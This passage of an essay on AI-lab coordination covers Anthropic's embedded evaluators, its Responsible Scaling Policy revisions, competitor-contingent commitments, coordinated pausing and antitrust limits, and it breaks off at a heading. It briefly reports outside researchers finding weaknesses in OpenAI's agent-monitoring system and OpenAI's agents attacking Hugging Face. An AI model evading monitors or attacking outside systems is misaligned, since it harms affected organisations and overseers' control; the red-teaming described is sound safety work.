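Anthropic's arrangement with outside evaluators has three levels. At the lowest, evaluators such as SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and may publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the top level, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees have Anthropic laptops,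 office space and internal tools broadly like those of the company's own risk assessment teams.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand cuts only in a few categories, such as customer data and legal advice, and METR may say publicly that it thinks a cut is unjustified, but not what was cut. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the main thing Anthropic withholds from evaluators is the design of its models. Anthropic does this because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. Withholding them could matter if, for example, a new design made a model's reasoning harder to read, which an evaluator would want to know early.

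thezvi blames the shortfall from "employee-like access" on the same problem. A company with nothing shameful to hide still has valuable secrets, and letting outsiders see everything is expensive and annoying. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, objects to the numbers instead. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He would judge the scheme by whether the team grows as the models do.

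METR's report of November 5 was the first serious test of the arrangement. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR published this finding even though a company promoting a slowdown would hardly choose to advertise it. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

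The finding also shows that the six-week delay is small compared with the speedup. Even if the delay stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks, which it does not, the company would be working at twice its old speed and would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

OpenAI has also let outsiders in. METR lists a three-week project, published on October 22, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. The test was useful, but three weeks on one system gives outsiders much less access than a permanent desk would.

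Karpf doubts that any voluntary version can last. Banks accept resident supervisors because the government requires them to, and he expects evaluators without that backing to give in to the companies. If Anthropic's entry-level staff earn around $400,000 and the evaluators beside them earn a fifth of that, he argues, the evaluators will soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. METR's November report is some evidence against him, but a company that can end the arrangement at any time has more influence over later reports than over the first.

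### The race to the top

Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" for his theory of why lone steps like these should spread. In the November essay he describes three ways it works. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once a lab publishes them. Responsible practices attract the best recruits, which pushes competitors to match them. Detailed public reports on risk help society oversee the industry. The idea is to spread responsible practices by "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and relying on something like market pressure, which he distinguishes from building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

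The theory works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the field most. Amodei says Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension, but that its record supports the strategy overall.

thezvi replies that Anthropic is running two races at once, one toward superintelligence and one toward better safety, and is drawing its competitors into both. If even the best safety practices are far from good enough, as he believes, the trade is a bad one. He also makes use of a footnote in which Amodei says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. A company could then give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence. The evidence from recruits worries him a little too. People who want a job at Anthropic have reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, so the companies they turned down may get an exaggerated idea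 of how much recruits care about it.

RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic with illustrative numbers. If AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 percent when anyone else does, then Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. This conclusion depends on the 60 percent staying the same. If Anthropic's departure took enough pressure off the others to raise their chance to 80 percent, stopping would do no harm, and if their chance rose further, stopping would help. The argument therefore needs an estimate of how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals. Amodei concedes that Anthropic does speed them up, but he has not offered an estimate.

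### When going first is likely to work

Promises from rivals are weak evidence that one developer's restraint is working. Better evidence would be a rival making a sacrifice it had not already planned, such as giving evaluators the right to publish without permission. By that standard, embedded evaluators are a partial success, and the delays in training have not yet had any clear effect on others. How Anthropic uses the delay also matters, even if no other developer copies it. Anthropic could show in January that it had used the time well by letting METR confirm what had improved before pretraining began. It would be a bad sign if the company started pretraining because Google had released something better.

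A lab with a large lead can more easily be the first to hold back, but it can use that lead only once. Anthropic used up part of its lead by holding back Mythos, and according to Amodei, the American labs are now rarely more than a few months apart.

Other developers are also more likely to follow one that holds back if they can see its reason. Harrison Dupré reported that Anthropic and Meta found similar breaches of their own after the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. After that, OpenAI had little need to explain its pause. The 2022 decision was made quietly, so it gave other developers no reason to follow it.

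Finally, rivals copy cheap practices sooner than expensive ones. Six desks and some legal work cost a frontier company almost nothing, whereas delaying a model can lose it customers. But rivals can adopt a weaker version of a cheap practice for even less money. A company can say that it has outside evaluators when it means a short review that it may keep secret.

OpenAI has begun what may be the next test of whether other developers follow one developer's example. It has decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, changes over time, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive. Its public reason is that it wants such scores to form the basis of shared limits. Rivals would lose little except secrecy by doing the same. If Google and Anthropic still keep their scores private in the spring, the example will have failed to spread despite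 being easy to follow and publicly explained.

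## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

A developer that goes first, as OpenAI is doing with its perplexity scores, can only hope that others will follow. It could instead announce what it will do if its rivals take care and if they don't. Anthropic calls such promises "competitor-contingent commitments." They let one company commit to its part of a recommendation that only a group can carry out. For example, a single lab can't protect the whole industry's models from theft, but it can promise to meet a certain security standard once the others have.

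The wording of such a promise matters when the person making it doesn't know what his rival will do. Suppose one of the two grocers can put up a notice that reads "Closed on Sundays if the shop opposite closes" or one that reads "Closed on Sundays unless the shop opposite opens." If he knows what his rival will do, both notices commit him to the same thing. If he doesn't know, he is free to open under the first notice but must stay closed under the second.

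AI companies have written both tightening and loosening clauses into their promises. A tightening clause adds to a modest promise when rivals are careful, while a loosening clause relaxes a demanding promise when rivals are careless.

### The policy of 2023 and its exit

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would need. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

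A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed the company to loosen its commitments. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency," for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer, not just a bad actor, was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

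Other companies wrote similar exceptions. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, OpenAI may relax a safeguard if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind left itself more discretion in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It presented some measures as recommendations to the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar protocols. Both companies revise these documents, so anyone relying on a clause should check the current version.

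OpenAI's clause is easier to check than Anthropic's was, because outsiders can see a release but have to guess whether a rival is "on track" to pass a threshold. OpenAI's clause also requires its protection to stay above the rival's. If OpenAI's protection is 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's is 2, OpenAI may drop toward 3 but not to 2.

### A column for the company and a column for the industry

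In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy on dangerous capabilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do about each capability from what the whole industry should do. Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem." It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do, but it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

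The columns differ most for AI that can do the work of a large team of top researchers. The industry column lists results that a developer would have to demonstrate. It calls for a strong argument that nobody, including hackers working for a powerful state, could steal the model's weights and use them to cause a catastrophe, which would probably take what RAND, a research institute, calls Security Level 4. It also calls for controls that even the company's chief executive can't get around. Anthropic's own column mostly lists work that the company promises to do: ambitious research projects on security, complete logs of its critical development work, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and reports that at least one outsider has reviewed.

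The industry column also depends on who has joined. Anthropic wrote that developers bound by a common safety regime don't need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If every capable state and company joined, each could use weaker security, which gives a lab an extra reason to want others to join.

Under the new policy, Anthropic must publish a report if it judges the industry's risks to be high and goes ahead partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. The report must explain the decision, what Anthropic knows about those competitors, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve it. The policy does not include a promise to pause that Anthropic could loosen if a rival were careless.

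### Three scenarios

Anthropic put its competitor-contingent commitments in an appendix. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, sets out three scenarios.

| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence needed | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will have one soon | Clear evidence about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
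| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument of that kind | Strong evidence about all of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | Strong evidence about that safeguard | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

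The top two rows depend on the term "highly capable." Anthropic applies it to a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also applies the term when AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

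In November, METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, which comes close to this line. According to Tech Trenches, METR thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80 percent of the speedup. But Anthropic's definition concerns AI capabilities overall and measures the doubling against the fastest sustained progress from before AI contributed much. Anthropic also decides whether its models have crossed the line. It could honestly decide either way, and deciding that they have could oblige it to delay.

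A leader's duty to delay is shorter than it looks, because delaying shrinks its lead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and counts a lead as significant only if it is at least three months. If it stops completely, its rivals gain a month on it every month, so the duty ends after three months. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the duty may never begin.

The scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures comes closest to a joint slowdown, but a single careless competitor can prevent it. For example, if lab B can show that its most advanced models are safe but lab C cannot, Anthropic has no duty to delay.

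One careful competitor is enough to trigger general upleveling. In August, OpenAI's new monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered. If that monitoring were significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could run it at a similar cost, Anthropic would have to try to match it. Because the test is whether Anthropic's cost would be similar to the competitor's, even an expensive safeguard counts if a competitor has paid for it.

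### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic would begin with strong safeguards and lower them only if competitors had weaker ones. Now it begins with weaker promises and adds stronger ones only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

A company's default matters when the evidence about its rivals is poor. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the rivals are careful, and a 40 percent chance that the company will find out for certain whether they are. With a loosening clause, the company keeps strong safeguards unless it learns that the rivals are careless, so it keeps them 80 percent of the time. With a tightening clause, it adopts strong safeguards only if it learns that the rivals are careful, which happens 20 percent of the time. The difference comes from the 60 percent of cases in which the company learns nothing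 and follows its default.

The better default depends on how likely rivals are to be careful. With the values in the two-lab table, strong safeguards are better for someone who puts that chance above 25 percent. A tightening clause is better for someone who thinks it is lower, as the main architect of the new policy does.

### Karnofsky's case against promising to slow down alone

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. In that July 2025 interview, he rejected the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

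He accepts that when everyone would be better off if everyone held back, as with littering, it is right to ask what would happen if all like-minded people did as you do. But he thinks too many AI companies don't want to slow down at all, because they don't believe in the risks or are willing to take them. These companies would be pleased if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to hire people who want to win. He expects that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off on balance. In the terms used earlier, the companies that don't want to slow down would rather everyone raced than everyone slowed down, so they are in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game.

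In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written for the policy's release, he adds three objections to promising a lone pause.

- Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that the company's models would cross the next thresholds within about two years. Protecting the weights against state-backed hackers by then would have meant pausing, possibly for years, or working under restrictions that amounted to much the same thing.
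- There is a wide gray zone between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping people make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused in the gray zone would look as if it were crying wolf.
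- The promise distorted the company's judgment. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

He thinks a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but he thinks nobody can define them well enough beforehand to promise one. He also argues that a proposal for everyone to stop is most credible when it comes from the leader of the race, so a company that drops back may lose the influence it needs to get others to agree.

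Karnofsky's claim that the race is not a coordination problem is weaker now than in 2025. Since then, the heads of four of the biggest labs have endorsed pacing, and OpenAI has halted training runs. Karnofsky allowed that things might change. But Meta's objections to a slowdown still support his argument, which requires only that one company near the frontier prefer to race.

His view also fits awkwardly with the policy he helped to write. Anthropic justified version 3 by citing a collective action problem, but Karnofsky doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem. If he is right, the scenario in which every competitor takes the necessary care will never arise. He seems to accept this. He describes the commitments that depend on competitors as a way to signal intentions, and thinks that both their benefits and drawbacks are "pretty low."

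Anthropic's judgment is still under pressure. If Anthropic is ahead and declares a model "highly capable," it may have to delay its work, so it has a reason to decide that the model falls short. The new policy reduces this pressure mainly because the duty to delay will apply less often.

### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, reacted badly to the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They describe three options for a company that can't meet its own standard in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the exit, which would tempt it to argue that it contributed little to the risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks. They prefer the last option, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

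They still worry that publishing a report that admits a model is dangerous probably would not cause a scandal, whereas deploying the model in breach of a promise would. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation.

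They also fear that other companies might imitate Anthropic by weakening their promises, but without adding the new reports. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a retreat that July, but one of its examples was companies that had once broadly refused military work, which is weak evidence that anyone copied Anthropic's change on pausing.

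thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break its word. But he holds that it broke promises on which people had relied, and that this makes it harder for labs and governments to trust one another in future. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He says that revising it took about a year of effort, so nobody could call the old promise easy to abandon.

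Both points matter to a rival deciding whether to rely on the new clauses. A promise that takes a year to undo is worth something, even though it can be undone. But under version 3.4, Anthropic may publish a revision on the same day it takes effect. A lab that slowed down because Anthropic had committed to match careful competitors could lose that assurance without warning. Giving ninety days' notice before any weakening would be a small burden on Anthropic and would make the clauses much more useful to others.

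### Who decides that a rival is careful?

Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether a scenario applies. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell and will then use its "best judgment." The policy doesn't define "clear evidence" or "strong evidence." Since a finding that all competitors are careful could force Anthropic to delay, it has a commercial reason to find the evidence insufficient.

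Karnofsky points out that a company can't easily learn what safeguards its rivals use or how capable their internal models are. A promise to pause unless there was proof that rivals were careless could therefore commit Anthropic to a very costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea. For this reason, he wants fewer binding promises and more competition over the quality of published reports.

But published reports aren't strong evidence by themselves. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic has written one safety framework to comply with California law and a different one that it treats as its real framework.

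Each company could instead help its rivals check its safety claims. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic found a convincing way to rule out catastrophic harm from misaligned models, it would publish the evidence or offer to share it privately with the companies concerned. An outside evaluator with staff inside several labs could do more, because it could tell each lab whether the others met a standard without revealing how. The evaluator would also decide whether the standard was met, rather than a company that stands to lose by the decision.

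### When everyone waits

Suppose two labs adopt the same tightening clause, each promising strong safeguards once the other has them. Both labs keep their promises if both have strong safeguards, but also if neither does. If neither has them, the clause doesn't require either lab to adopt them first.

With more labs, the outcome can depend on a single one. Suppose lab A will slow down whatever the others do, B will once one other lab has, C once two have, D once three have, and E once all four of the others have. A slows down, then B, and eventually all five. Now suppose A also waits for one other lab to go first. Then no lab slows down, although each is as willing as before to take part in a joint slowdown.

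Anthropic's duty when it is in the lead could provide the missing first move, but only if it has a long lead and a highly capable model. The first moves of 2026 were made outside these clauses. Anthropic presented its delay in pretraining and its pause in general releases, which Scripps News reported on November 30, as its own decisions rather than responses to a competitor's actions. Since April, Anthropic has stated in the policy that it may pause even when none of the three scenarios applies.

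Labs can also solve the problem by making their commitments depend on each other's promises instead of each other's conduct. Two labs that each promise to slow once the other has slowed will both keep waiting. They can avoid this if each promises to slow on March 1 provided the other has signed the same promise by then, because each can sign without slowing first. Parfit's conditional promises work this way.

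### Would you stop if everyone else did?

Protesters have asked the companies for a simple version of this promise. About 200 people planned to march on the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on July 11, 2026. Trazzi, an organizer, wrote that they wanted each company's chief to promise to stop work on stronger models if China and all the other big AI companies stopped too. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired the demand's "elegance" and wrote that he wouldn't have joined a march against AI in general. Under the demand, no company has to stop until every other major lab has "credibly" stopped, so a chief executive can't answer that stopping alone would be useless.

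Some executives have come close to agreeing to a pause. Asked at Davos whether he would advocate one to let regulation and society catch up, Hassabis said "I think so," according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He did not promise that Google DeepMind would join it.

Axios reported that Anthropic went further on June 4, becoming the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Its conditions, according to Quartz (2026), are that several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agree to stop on the same terms and that each can check the others. Anthropic warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a company that secretly continued might take the lead.

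Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge "that never has to be kept" because one of the rivals would always refuse. Simple arithmetic supports the complaint. Suppose a lab promises to slow if all four of its main rivals do, and each rival has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all four agree is only 41 percent, and it falls to zero if one is certain to refuse. If the lab needs only three of the four, the chance is 82 percent, or 51 percent if one is certain to refuse. In the earlier case of five developers, where four are enough to bring the risk down, a promise that needs three rivals matches that threshold because the lab itself is the fourth.

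A company should still answer the protesters' question, because either answer is useful. Rivals would learn from a yes that the company would accept a joint slowdown, which they can't infer from its refusal to slow down alone, and from a no that coordination isn't the obstacle. Amodei calls a pause "undesirable" partly because of AI's benefits, and that reason would still apply if every lab stopped. If it is decisive for him, Anthropic's June conditions describe a pause that its chief executive would not want. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, is clearer. He wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause or slowdown looked like a real alternative.

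A company's statement that it would stop "if everyone did" means little unless it includes terms. Without them, the company can decide later that some distant start-up is part of "everyone", or that no proof that the others have stopped is credible. It should name the companies that would have to join, the evidence it would accept and how long it would stop.

### A sample clause

Anthropic has said it will publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A document like that could include a promise that depends on what rivals do. The following invented example assumes the five companies concerned are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI.

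1. *Trigger.* This clause takes effect on March 1, 2027, if at least three of the other four companies have published it in the same words by then.
2. *Evidence.* An outside evaluator with access to each participant's computing records reports publicly every two weeks on whether that participant is complying. A participant that refuses access counts as not complying.
3. *Duty.* For 90 days, the company will not begin pretraining any model that it expects to be more capable than its best existing one.
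4. *Expiry.* The duty ends after 90 days. The company may end it sooner, with 14 days' public notice, if the evaluator reports that fewer than four participants are complying, or if a company outside the five releases a model better than any participant's.

Each part of the clause addresses one of the problems above. The clause does not bind a company until enough others have published it too, so nobody has to slow down first, and no single company can block it. The evaluator judges the evidence because it loses nothing by finding that a rival is careful. The fixed end date keeps the company from having to choose between pausing indefinitely and breaking its promise, and the notice period gives rivals warning. However, a competition authority may see identical clauses published by rivals as an agreement between them.

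A participant could evade the duty by putting all its effort into further training of a model it already has, then truthfully reporting that it had begun no pretraining. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which shows how much progress can continue in this way. The drafters could instead limit all the computing power that a participant spends on making models more capable. Someone would then have to separate capability research from safety research, and a company that did this itself could classify almost anything as safety research.

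A participant could also deliberately trigger the expiry by licensing its best methods to a company outside the five, waiting for that company to release a stronger model, and then giving its 14 days' notice. The drafters could exclude models built with a participant's help, but the evaluator would then need to read the participants' contracts as well as their computing records. A company that wanted the clause to work would have little reason to refuse that access.

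## Reaching an agreement among developers

The sample clause binds a company only after three others have published it in the same words. This condition lets a chief executive move from "we should slow down" to "I should slow down," because her duty starts only once her rivals have committed. A full agreement among developers has to make the same step possible, and it needs four things.

- *A defined act.* If one lab takes "slow down" to mean two more months of testing and another takes it to mean no new training, each can keep its word and still believe the other has cheated.
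- *A known number of participants.* Among the five developers, of whom four must slow, a lab should hold back if three others are sure to. If only two are, it would lose 5 units for nothing.
- *Verification.* In the assurance game with a disastrous lone slowdown, a lab had to be seven-eighths sure of its rival. A signature alone rarely makes anyone that sure.
- *A response to breach.* Participants need to know beforehand what they may do if one of them cheats. Otherwise the honest ones may keep paying for nothing, or quit at the first rumor.

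### Pausing together after a failed test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a five-step scheme in which a discovery, rather than a set date, triggers a pause.

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
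3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

A pause covers training, releases, the publication of related research, and customers' access to similar models already on sale. Participants therefore can't publish the weights of frontier models, because nobody could withdraw them later.

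An agreement to pause together also changes a lab's incentives when it judges its own test results. Suppose a lab is two months ahead and finds that its new model can break into hospital networks. If it pauses alone for three months, it ends up a month behind. If everyone with a similar model pauses too, it keeps its lead, so it has less reason to explain the result away. Karnofsky felt that kind of pressure at Anthropic. But under such an agreement, a lab could also exaggerate an alarming result to delay a rival's better model, so someone other than the labs should decide whether a model has failed.

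Alaga and Schuett don't define what counts as failing or which models count as "similar." Both gaps would have mattered in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta later found comparable breaches of their own, but with "similar" undefined, each could have argued that its models were different.

Parts of the scheme now exist, though no lab has promised to pause because of a rival's discovery.

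| Step | In place by December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Labs test their own models and let outsiders test some | A common test and a common line for failure |
| The developer pauses | OpenAI stopped training runs in August and September | A duty owed to anyone outside the company |
| Others learn of it and pause | OpenAI disclosed its incidents, and the US and China have a hotline for reporting AI incidents | A promise to pause in response |
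| Investigation | OpenAI repaired its controls, and outsiders attacked its monitoring system | A right for outsiders to investigate every incident |
| Resumption | Each company resumes when it is satisfied | Agreed safety thresholds |

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. It could be voluntary, with public pressure as the only sanction, which is roughly where American companies are now. Developers could agree collectively to pause. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed its tests. Or a law could require both the tests and the pauses.

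Anthropic and OpenAI may be close to having a common auditor, since METR has staff inside Anthropic and has also tested OpenAI's monitoring. But neither company has announced a clause under which METR would alert one of them to a danger it found at the other. As for legislation, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Illinois requires safety audits, California has set up a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act. The firm lists risk management, governance and outside evaluation among the bill's contents, but no duty to pause.

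In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts were judging what "labs", in the plural, should do, so the survey doesn't show what they think one lab should do if it expects the others to carry on.

### What people do in cooperation experiments

If most people cooperated without contracts or inspectors, an agreement could be simple. Economists have tested this with games played for money.

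In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), 44 students played in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token it received. Giving a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 tokens but paid the group 1.6 in total. If all four gave everything, each got 32 tokens, and if nobody gave, each kept 20. A player who gave nothing while the other three gave everything got 44.

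The students also filled in a table of how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. For one randomly chosen member of each group, the table decided the real contribution, so the answers affected how much money the students earned. Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more the more the others gave. Thirty percent gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14 percent gave more as the others' average rose to about half of their tokens, and less as it rose further.

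Most conditional cooperators gave a little less than the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues think this helps to explain why cooperation usually decays when people play repeatedly, as each player gives slightly less than she saw others give and the others respond by giving less too. Free riders speed up the decline. If the five developers were like five students drawn at random from this sample, the chance that at least four were conditional cooperators would be 19 percent. An agreement that depends on goodwill would usually fail, so it would need some penalty that also gets developers who aren't conditional cooperators to comply.

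Milinski, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2008) studied a shared target in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six students each had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account held €120 at the end, a fair share of €20 each, everyone kept what was left of their own money. If it didn't, they risked losing all of it.

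| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Expected money left if nobody pays | Money left after paying a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 percent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 percent | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups that faced a small risk had little financial reason to pay. It is more discouraging that half the groups facing a 90 percent risk also failed, although they missed the target only narrowly. The groups knew exactly how much they needed and what would happen if they fell short, whereas AI companies know neither, and their leaders disagree about the size of the risk.

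Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how uncertainty about the threshold for a shared loss affects cooperation. Ten players could each contribute up to 20 chips to a common pot, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid each player €0.05, but if the pot held fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players could announce targets and pledges before contributing, and most groups reached 150. In another version, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and players learned it only after contributing. Those groups almost always fell short. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

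The reason is how much a player gains by buying more chips. If the line is known to be at 150 and the other nine players will supply 135 chips, the last player can save €15 by buying 15 chips for €6. If the line is uncertain, each chip above the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip also pays her €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. So the group does best if everyone buys every chip, but no player gains individually from buying the expensive ones. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible lines in stages, and cooperation recovered only when the range was small.

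The five developers face the same difficulty. As before, the fall in risk is worth 100 and slowing costs a lab 5. Suppose that each lab's own share of the benefit is 20. If four labs must slow and three others certainly will, even a selfish lab gains by joining, because it gets 20 and gives up 5. Now suppose that nobody knows how many labs must slow, and that every number from one to five is equally likely. Each lab that slows then raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is worth 4 to the lab itself, less than its cost, but 20 to the world. A selfish lab therefore won't slow under this uncertainty, but a lab that cares about everyone still has a good reason to. The uncertainty also makes research on where the danger starts more valuable, since a more precise answer could give companies that act only for themselves a reason to slow.

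In applying these results to AI developers, the small sums involved may matter less than the fact that the players were individuals. In *Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment?*, Kocher, Martinsson and Visser (2008) raised the stakes in a similar game and found no significant change in cooperation. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter, Vevea and colleagues (2003) reviewed many experiments and found that groups dealing with other groups compete more than individuals do. A chief executive may be willing to cooperate if others do, but also answers to a board that may not be.

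Other differences favor the companies. Five executives can talk for months, hire inspectors and sign contracts, which the students could not do. The percentages in these experiments therefore poorly predict what AI companies will do. The comparisons between versions of a game are more useful, because there is no obvious reason a vague danger line would help companies when it hurt students.

### Competition law

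Unlike students in an experiment, competing companies face legal limits on what they can promise each other. Holland & Knight explain that American courts judge agreements between rivals under the Sherman Act in two ways. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or cutting output purely to restrict supply, are illegal *per se*, meaning that the court doesn't ask whether they did any good. Courts judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement worded as "We will jointly invest in safety research while each setting our own timelines" is therefore much safer for the companies than one worded as "we will slow down together."

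Safety is a weak defense for an agreement among developers that would otherwise violate antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding among its members because cheap engineering would be dangerous. A judge who applied the same reasoning to AI might refuse to weigh the risk of catastrophe against subscribers' interest in better chatbots.

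Like a price-fixing cartel, a pacing agreement needs a defined act, known members, a way to catch cheats and a punishment for them. The better the agreement is at getting each lab to do its part, the more it resembles what antitrust prosecutors look for.

#### The subscribers' lawsuit

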